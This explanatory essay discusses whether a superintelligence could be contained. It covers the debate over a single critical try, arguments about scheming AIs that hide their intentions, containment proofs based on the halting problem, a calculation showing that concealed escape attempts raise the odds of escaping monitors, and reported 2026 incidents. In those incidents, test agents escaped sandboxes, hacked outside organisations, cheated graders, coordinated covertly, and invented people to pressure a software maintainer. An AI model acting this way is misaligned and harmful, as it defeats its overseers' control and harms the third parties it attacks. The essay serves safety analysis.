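An AI planning a takeover might also have only one try, because if people caught it, they could shut it down and search for others like it. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay replied that people would have to notice the attempt. An AI whose plan failed unnoticed could try again, while humanity would get no second attempt after losing. Commenters also argued that having only one try matters little against a weak enough opponent, as when a competent chess player has one game against a baby. The AI's risk of being caught therefore makes people safer while AIs are near human level, but it protects them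 less as AIs become more capable than people.

### Would bad tendencies show early?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, posted a response to the book in 2025. His employer has an interest in continuing to build AI, but he didn't argue that AI would be safe by default. He objected to dividing history into Before and After. Capabilities had risen continuously so far, across many models from several companies, and he saw no single moment at which an AI would go from helpless to unstoppable.

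He rewrote the story of Bob to match. His version has many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last. The first does short programming tasks, and later ones work as interns, then as senior staff who manage other Bobs. Eventually a Bob becomes the mayor of a town, then runs a province and finally a country. For the final step to come as a surprise, every earlier Bob would have had to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else.

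Barak thinks that is very unlikely, partly because companies would be running so many copies. Even if every copy weighed the risks of escaping correctly, people might still catch some of those that tried. He therefore expects a series of increasingly large failures long before any could kill everyone. He also admits that humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots" and that people might explain the failures away.

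The break-in at Hugging Face fits his prediction fairly well, but we can't learn from it whether other systems are hiding something, because an AI that hides successfully produces no incident.

The strongest counter-replies are that behaviour can change suddenly even when capability rises smoothly. One commenter on Barak's post described an AI that keeps track of its own chance of taking over. Suppose its estimate rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act when the estimate reaches 23 percent. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and then attempts a takeover. If its developers can trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it will act on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent, giving them an 82 percent chance of stopping it and learning from the attempt. Developers might therefore be able to bring the change in behaviour forward to a safer moment, though at a considerable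 risk.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggested a different way the evidence could run out. He was discussing scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. Suppose AIs above a certain capability level can reliably hide their scheming, but can't take over until they reach a much higher level. Researchers can then study only schemers below the first level, although their methods must work at the second. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding. Greenblatt called this example relatively pessimistic and agreed with Barak that people could probably study scheming in advance, but he doubted that they were on track to do it in time.

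Training could also hide the problem without any planning by the AI. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming warned that developers have commercial reasons to train away whatever misbehaviour they observe. The rate they measure will then fall towards zero, which will look like progress even if the cause remains. Barak's growing series of failures might therefore never appear.

### Why the late flaws decide the result

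An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the flaws that people can't see early. Suppose a superintelligence would have 20 independent flaws, and any flaw left unfixed would be fatal. Eighteen are visible in weaker systems, where developers can experiment, and they fix each with probability 0.99. The other two appear only when the AI is already dangerous, so people have to fix them in advance by theory. If theory fixes each of these with probability 0.5, the chance that people fix all 20 is

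0.99¹⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 0.21

If the probability that theory works rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of success rises from 21 to 68 percent. If developers instead perfected their work on the 18 visible flaws and left the theory at 0.5, the chance would rise only to 25 percent.

The next table also includes the case where half the flaws appear late, as Yudkowsky guesses. Developers still fix each visible flaw with probability 0.99.

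| Late flaws out of 20 | Theory fixes each with probability 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 68% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 32% | 82% |

In the last column, the number of flaws that appear late makes no difference, because developers are as good at fixing unseen flaws as visible ones. An optimist who expects lessons from weaker systems to carry over almost perfectly can accept the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky, but the optimist's assumptions fit that column, while Yudkowsky's fit somewhere near the bottom left.

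Assuming that the fixes are independent may make the chance of success look too low. If a good theory would fix both late flaws and a bad one would miss both, the chance of success is 42 percent instead of 21 when each flaw has a 0.5 chance of being fixed. It helps if the fixes succeed or fail together because all of them have to work, whereas a shared cause of failure is harmful with backups because only one is needed. The assumption that every flaw is fatal is also harsh, since people might survive the damage from some flaws and learn from them.

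### How much carries over from weaker systems?

Several people who replied to *Irretrievability* thought the two sides were closer than they sounded. Greenblatt said that both agree there will be a first critical try and both expect experiments to teach something. They disagree about how much of that learning will carry over to that try, and he thought Yudkowsky's essay did nothing to settle that question.

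Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky's supporters had accused of misrepresenting him, gave a similar account. He wrote that each level of capability carries some probability of a catastrophe that people can't reverse, and that work with weaker AIs can change that probability substantially. The size of the change depends on how much time people have with the weaker AIs, whether they use it well, and how closely those AIs resemble the stronger ones.

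Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, once observed that a machine built in America usually still works in Australia, so a change of conditions doesn't always matter. Yudkowsky replies in his essay that going from weak AI to superintelligence is a much bigger change than going from a NASA test chamber to space. NASA also understood space far better than anyone understands the workings of an AI. He is probably right about the size of the change, but size alone doesn't determine whether a change is dangerous. Some large changes are harmless, and the unusual route of Ariane 5 showed that a small one can be fatal.

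Small satellites called cubesats offer modest evidence. A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay wrote that about half of those launched up to around 2009 never made contact or went silent within days, and that the later failure rate was nearer 20 percent. He attributed much of the improvement to companies launching many copies of one satellite and to teams buying types of parts that had flown before. Experience carried over well when new satellites used the same parts as old ones.

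New AI models are often less similar to their predecessors than that. Kokotajlo pointed out that developers test many changes at small scale, combine them in one large model, and then find out what it can do. He also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI would help build the next. If people faced just one, with no difficulty beyond the usual overoptimism, he would give them about a two-thirds chance of success. The chance of passing two independent tries at those odds is 44 percent (2/3 × 2/3). After accounting for competitive pressure and the poor understanding of how AI works, he put the chance that companies fail on their current plans at 80 or 90 percent. His estimates are personal judgments.

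His breakdown also suggests two ways to improve the odds. People can test the system in conditions very close to those of its real use, so that using it for real is less of a first try. They can also make that try less critical by adding monitoring and other layers of protection, so that a misaligned AI could do damage but not take control.

Developers could measure at least part of what carries over from one model to the next. Before training a new model, they could write down the failures they expect and commit to reusing the previous model's successful fixes unchanged. If there were few unexpected failures over several generations and the old fixes kept working, Barak and Christiano would have good evidence for their view. Yudkowsky's view would look stronger if each generation failed in ways nobody had predicted, or if the old fixes stopped working.

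Even a long run of good results would come from models that had no real chance of taking over. To learn about the step that worries Yudkowsky most, researchers need to know whether a model behaves differently when it believes it could take over. They can try to create that belief in a weaker model, but the result is informative only if the model doesn't realise it is being tested.

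## Could a superintelligence be contained?

Critical tries would matter much less if people could build a box that held any AI they put in it. If a superintelligence turned out to be misaligned, its developers could correct it and try again. Premise 1 of the pessimistic argument is that no such box is possible. Some computer scientists claim to have proved this, but their proofs establish less than the titles of their papers suggest.

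### An AI that only answers questions

The simplest proposal is to seal the AI off from the world and let it only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave this idea its first full treatment in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) and called such a system an Oracle AI. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that was free to act, but would still be potentially dangerous.

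Suppose doctors ask a sealed AI for a cancer drug and it prints a formula. The formula is useless until chemists make the drug and patients take it, and by then the AI has affected the world outside. If nobody acts on its answers, the AI is well contained, but there was little reason to build it. Restricting the answers reduces both the danger and the benefit. An AI that may reply only yes or no can still use 20 replies to choose among about a million courses of action (2²⁰). That gives it far less influence than a formula would, but 20 such replies are also much less likely to lead to a cure.

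The trade-off is mildest when people can check an answer without trusting its author. A program could verify the Riemann proof, so Claude didn't need to be trustworthy. A drug trial is a weaker check because it reveals only effects that appear during the trial. People have no check even that strong for advice on how to run an economy or align the next AI.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy had a more modest goal, a container in which developers could safely test an AI of unknown motives and abilities before using it. They warned that the tests themselves might be dangerous, since an AI with at least human-level intelligence could have reasons to tamper with its test environment or talk its operators into something unwise.

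A test facility does not avoid the trade-off, even though nobody has to build anything the AI designs, because the developers will still act on the test results. If a good result leads them to release the AI, an AI trying to get out can do so by behaving well during the tests.

### Yudkowsky's box experiments

In the early 2000s, people often told Yudkowsky that a boxed AI would be harmless because they would just refuse to let it out. He answered with a game in which he played the AI and a volunteer who was sure they could resist played the gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win by refusing until the time ran out. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or favours, and both players agreed never to reveal the conversation.

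He played twice in 2002, and both gatekeepers let him out. He then played three more games for stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped, later explaining that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Three wins out of five is a striking result for a game that the gatekeeper can win by repeating the word "no". It shows that people's confidence in their own resistance doesn't prove much. But it is weak evidence about real containment, mainly because outsiders can't read the transcripts to see whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would work on a trained guard or to one that made sense only in a game. A gatekeeper might have let the person playing the AI win to draw attention to the danger. The volunteers also knew that releasing him would harm nobody. With only five games, the 95 percent confidence interval for his success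 rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent, and the players weren't a random sample.

The game made escape easier than it should be in practice, because no sensible laboratory would let one person open the box alone after a two-hour chat. It also made escape harder, because a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. Without the transcripts, nobody can work out which difference matters more.

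### The argument from the halting problem

A laboratory could try to avoid human weakness by giving the gatekeeper's job to a program. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no program could do that job perfectly. Their proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever.

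Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case. Suppose one could, and call it Halts. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, which takes any program's code and uses Halts to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is yes and stops if it is no. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore runs forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Halts is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

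Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm in four steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program and input, and write a new program that runs the first one in isolation and then, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when the original one stops. The harm-checker's verdict on the new program therefore also reveals whether the original stops.
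4. The original could have been any program at all, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm-checker.

Nobody has to run the harmful program for this argument to work, since the checker only has to judge it. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably assume that it can run any program a computer can run and that at least one action available to it is harmful.

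*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of a program that a checker can't yet judge. It relies on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception. The program goes through the even numbers looking for an exception and opens a safe only if it finds one. It counts as safe if the conjecture is true and unsafe if it is false, so certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture. The program passed all of Pérez-Acle's tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

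Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is much more general. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which are often easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because displaying superintelligence is also a property of what a program does.

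That inference overextends the theorem. Adding two numbers correctly is a property of the same kind, so no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it adds correctly, but people still have calculators they can trust.

### What the proof leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act the rest of the time. This definition is unusual because containment doesn't ordinarily require predictions. A locked steel cage holds a tiger or a rabbit, even if the keeper can't tell which is inside. Their theorem shows that no strategy can perfectly separate harmful actions from harmless ones, but it doesn't rule out confining a superintelligence without making that distinction. They do discuss sealing a superintelligence off completely, but object that people would lose its benefits.

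A checker can also be useful without being perfect. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 programs, of which 900 are harmless. A cautious checker runs only those it can prove harmless, say 600, and rejects the other 400, which include all 100 harmful programs and 300 harmless ones. Turing's result means that such a checker will always reject some harmless programs, but the checker can still block every harmful one. If the AI deliberately writes programs that are impossible to judge, the checker will reject those too.

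Pérez-Acle formalizes this idea. He shows that any reliable list of permitted programs must leave out some safe ones, and that making the list longer never fixes this completely. But a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It can use a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. He also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the undecidable cases come mostly from programs designed to cause trouble.

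Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated a version of this reply and rejected it. They accept that engineers can prove things about restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a superintelligence restricted in this way would be useless, because helping with epidemics or climate change would require a fully general programming language and information about the whole state of the world.

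This practical worry is plausible, but it isn't part of Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem. Engineers have proved important properties of particular programs, even though the general programming languages they used also allow programs that nobody can judge. Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that people use phone apps even though nobody can prove that opening one won't start a nuclear war. They admit that computability theory can't settle whether a superintelligence could be safe in the same practical sense.

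One of their examples has since given some support to the opposing view. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many marks as possible on an endless tape before it stops. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 nobody knew whether the best known five-state machine, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, held the record, because about 40 others might still beat it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it does, and a computer checked the proof. The collaborators had no general method, but they found enough special methods to cover every five-state machine. However, a sixth state makes the problem enormously harder. A six-state machine found by 2010 stops only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, and it is still a tiny program compared with any AI.

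The difficulty of checking large neural networks has little to do with the halting problem. That problem requires unlimited memory, and real computers have a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in theory go through them all. But a computer with one megabit of memory, much less than a cheap phone has, can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Pérez-Acle proves that if a rule covers only a program's first million steps, a checker can always decide whether the program obeys it, but for some programs this will take about as long as running them.

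Even Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes the results on the difficulty of verification as worst-case results. They rule out a general procedure that certifies any AI under open-ended conditions, but they don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

### Building the AI from proven parts

Even if no method can check every AI, developers might build one that is easy to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose starting with a few operations that provably have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, so that everything built this way has the property too. They also want every such AI to stop after a limited number of steps, so that there is always a finished output to examine.

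In their simplest design, a second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then provably never releases an output that the judge would reject. The proof is valid, but it leaves all the difficulty in writing the judge. If the AI prints a formula for a drug, the judge must determine whether that drug is dangerous, and nobody knows how to write a program that can. Proving that an AI never sends data to another computer is a realistic goal because people can define exactly what that means, but they have no such definition for "never harms anyone".

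Loops are another problem. A language model always finishes calculating its next word, but an agent runs the model repeatedly and may also determine when to stop. A judge that approves each step separately can't guarantee what the steps will do together. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop, though this somewhat limits what the agent can do. The title of their journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), overstates the result. In the earlier version, they say that guaranteeing an AI will stop doesn't make it aligned and only makes it possible in principle to find out whether it is.

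A superintelligence might also rewrite itself after passing inspection. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will keep a safety property after it next modifies itself. He concludes that only an AI that has stopped changing in any important way can be permanently certified as safe.

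The cautious checker is a partial answer here as well. Developers could pause the AI before each change and refuse any change that doesn't come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar scheme and objects mainly that it leaves the AI idle while it waits and rules out safe changes whose proofs are too complex. These are real drawbacks, especially for a company whose competitors don't wait, but they limit speed and capability rather than safety. He also accepts that whether a particular system would go wrong has to be learned by observation and can't be settled in advance by a general theorem.

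### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the broadest case against the possibility of control. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he tries to prove that people can't have both complete control of an advanced AI and complete safety. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

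| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym for their own good |

His argument against explicit control comes closest to a proof. An AI given the order "Disobey!" can obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order, so no AI can follow every possible order. This is correct, but an AI that replied that the order made no sense would still be under control in every way that matters. Soldiers can't follow contradictory orders either, and armies still function.

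He objects to delegated control on philosophical grounds. He argues that an AI that did what people would want if they were wiser would be serving the values of those imaginary people, and might end up replacing real people with them. This is a serious objection to one proposal, but it depends on debatable claims about identity and values. He then treats the two middle kinds of control as compromises between the extremes, and says these compromises guarantee neither safety nor control. He may be right, but he doesn't prove it.

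Yampolskiy also cites established theorems from other fields. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, for example, proved that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He reasons that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the theorem concerns only the best possible regulators. Others can still work, as a prison wall usually holds prisoners without being a model of their minds.

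*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), by the lawyer Tam Hunt and Yampolskiy, gives a popular version of the case, arguing that control requires people to explain an AI's choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. To predict everything a superintelligence would do, people would have to be as intelligent as it is. This is plausible for predicting individual choices, but not for predicting limits on those choices. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but can predict that the grandmaster won't move a bishop like a knight, because the rules forbid it. It is an open question whether people can impose rules on a superintelligence that are as firm as those of chess.

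Yampolskiy demands certainty throughout. He writes that for threats to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety", and his essay with Hunt rejects probabilistic confidence as insufficient. Yet it also says that people have only probabilistic confidence in mathematical proofs. By that standard nothing is controllable, not even the tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy accepts people can fully control. Cutting the risk of extinction from 50 percent to 0.1 percent would also be an enormous achievement, even though 0.1 percent is still far too high.

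The rest of the case generalizes from past failures. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) list locks that burglars have picked, prisons that inmates have escaped and a long series of AI mistakes. (The second author appears to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) They conclude that every security system will eventually fail, which they call the Fundamental Theorem of Security, and add that if yours hasn't failed, you should "just wait longer".

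The claim that every containment system eventually fails rests on examples rather than a proof, so it isn't a theorem. No observation could refute it either, because any system that hasn't failed yet could still fail later. The list of examples also has the same selection bias as a list of lost spacecraft, since it leaves out the locks that nobody picked. Most importantly, "eventually" doesn't specify how long containment would last. A box that fails after 500 years might give people enough time to align the superintelligence inside it, while one that fails in a week would be nearly useless.

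The induction still deserves some weight. People who design security systems regularly overlook flaws, and attackers regularly find them. A superintelligence would be a better attacker than any in the list, so the danger is probably greater than the record indicates. This gives us reason to expect a box to fail sooner than its builders think. That conclusion is weaker than Yampolskiy's, but it is enough to make relying on a box alone reckless.

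### Would a superintelligence make mistakes too?

Optimists sometimes reply that a superintelligence would also be fallible, and that people would need to catch it only once. A system can greatly outperform people without being perfect, and the best evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program played poorly by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

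So a system can be far better than people at a task and still have flaws that people can exploit. But the researchers found KataGo's flaw by training against it over a huge number of games, and KataGo didn't learn from its defeats or try to hide its weaknesses. Developers might have the same advantages over an AI they can copy and test, but not over one that has already escaped.

The limits of computation also apply to the AI. No program, however intelligent, can solve the halting problem, so a superintelligence couldn't always work out whether an apparent gap in its box was a trap its guards had set. It might still take the risk, since it can act without certainty, as people do.

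Whether one mistake is enough depends on how often the guards notice attempts compared with how often attempts succeed. Suppose each attempt to escape has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of alerting the guards, who then shut the AI down for good. Otherwise nothing happens and the AI tries again. Its chance of getting out before the guards catch it is

1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9 percent

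If the AI hides its attempts so well that the guards notice only one in 1,000, its chance rises to 91 percent (1 / 1.1), even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. Good monitoring can therefore matter as much as strong barriers. The AI could improve its odds further by waiting for an opportunity that was likely to work and hard to notice.

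## What do the AI containment failures of 2026 show?

Until 2026, arguments about containing an AI relied mostly on theory, role-playing games and comparisons with locks. That year, AI agents under test reached the live systems of real organisations several times, and some of the testers published what had gone wrong. None of the agents was close to superintelligent. The incidents are useful mainly because they show how skilled developers build and guard containment systems in practice, and how long they take to notice a flaw.

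### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off its customer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack.

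METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not yet public. METR stands by its conclusions but admits it was wary of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Its counts are estimates because it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

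The agents were trying to pass the test, which was probably impossible for many of them. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already found their answers by cheating, but they believed a grader would check their methods. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The break-in was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

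OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May a team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed a shared service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders who handled the crash hadn't understood that the agents were communicating with one another, so they fixed only part of the problem.

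Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, while following up an alert about its internal network.

This resembles Challenger more than Viking 1, because people had the relevant evidence and didn't act on it. OpenAI also had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods with hindsight, so the next incident would be a fairer test.

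### An internet connection nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them its model Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left it with access. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in much the same way, when two competent teams made different assumptions about the data passed between them.

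In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained a company's credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. A newer research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but accepts that three incidents with different tasks can't establish a trend.

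Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who ran the same setup 1,000 times would have a 96 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### An internet connection left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found much higher rates of misbehaviour in one experiment. It gave agents a hacking challenge 122 times and deliberately left them with internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that agents sometimes came close to causing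 it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models didn't misbehave in any of their 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused what earlier agents had left behind. AISI had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, which made them look unsolvable by permitted means. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

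AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it was too slow to revisit that decision. Its agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, several days after OpenAI's disclosure. A second testing firm reported similar cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

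### Meta, Australia and Google

Less is known about several other incidents. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists Meta among the companies whose agents left their test environments and reached outside organisations that summer. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that in Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files and wrote others to an internal government server, and that the government began a forensic investigation.

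The Google case began with another company's experiment. In October the research firm Trajectory Labs told agents to get the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. It wanted to see how far they would go with an impossible task. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that on 20 October about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the relevant benchmark. Some posed as staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. The agents' persistence was no surprise in an experiment designed to test it, but the firm made a mistake by letting them target a real organisation.

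Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. Some of these may turn out to be harmless. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested the allegations and that the figure of 80 doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

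### How long did it take to notice?

The table covers the incidents with the clearest dates. The numbers in brackets are days since the agents' first action against an outside system.

| Incident | Date | Developer or tester noticed | Public learned | Harm | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9) | Attack 16 July (5), OpenAI's role 21 July (10) | Stolen credentials, code and some private data | Cheating on unsolvable tasks, with key safeguards and monitors off |
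| Anthropic and three organisations | April onwards | 24 July (85–114) | 30 July (91–120) | Access to real data, malicious package on 15 systems | Misunderstanding that left the internet on |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July (up to 3) | 4 August (10) | None found | Open internet, hard or faulty tasks, no live monitoring |
| OpenAI and an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes, California alleges | By 25 September (5) | Limited internet access | Configuration error |

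Anthropic's figure is a range because it dates its earliest case only to the month of April. Its delay was the longest because nobody had been checking the records for this problem. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. The date of the September disclosure comes from the Press Trust of India.

OpenAI's nine days would also be much longer if the count started on 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet without permission through the shared service. That was 54 days before the alert of 19 July. Staff noticed the access within days but didn't recognise how serious it was, so a faster alarm alone would not have solved the problem.

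An alarm also has to lead somebody to stop the agents. On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after its alert to start shutting down the tests. In that time, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A more capable intruder might have used those credentials to disable the alarm, which would have been a common-cause failure. AISI responded faster, ending all its runs within about an hour of its alert.

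In August OpenAI announced a new rule for its most severe alerts. Staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. California alleges that on 20 September the run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the problem. If that is true, and the alert was in the most severe category, the rule failed less than four weeks after OpenAI announced it.

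### Pauses and repairs

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found suspicious records in its review. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its testing partners. It also paused some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary. AISI is adding finer network controls and monitors that can block an agent during a test.

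OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to safety work. OpenAI also isolated its sandboxes more strictly, and it now requires monitoring of written reasoning when it uses tools in training or testing any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is expanding the training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

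The September escape led to a second pause in training, this time covering OpenAI's most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. It also barred internet access for this training.

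Outsiders can't yet confirm that the repairs worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

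After California sued, OpenAI denied systematically neglecting safety and said that every large developer faces the same risks. It is also letting METR, Apollo Research and two other groups study its internal systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material.

### The pessimistic reading

Pessimists can point out that the human mistakes were ordinary. Two teams misunderstood each other about an internet connection, an on-call engineer let a test continue, and an institute kept using a setting that had been safe with weaker models. These were some of the best-funded teams in the field, and they knew they were testing hacking ability. If they can't contain today's agents, they are unlikely to contain a superintelligence by the same methods. These failures support premise 3 better than the loss of any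 spacecraft does, because they involve AI directly.

"Configuration mistake" describes Anthropic's case and OpenAI's September escape, but it understates what happened in July, when agents used previously unknown flaws to escape a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. This is worse for containment because the agents might have escaped even if more careful staff had configured everything correctly.

The repairs also weaken the optimists' case. OpenAI's first repair, in early July, failed about a day after testing resumed. The September escape came after weeks of security work. Trajectory Labs ran its experiment with impossible tasks after both OpenAI and AISI had named such tasks as a cause of their own incidents.

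Even a large improvement may not be enough when a developer runs so many agents. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for customers could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. If that had reduced the 700 attackers to seven, the attack might still have happened, because a single agent started the main message board and the others built on what they found there. There could also have been fewer than seven, since many agents joined only after reading others' messages.

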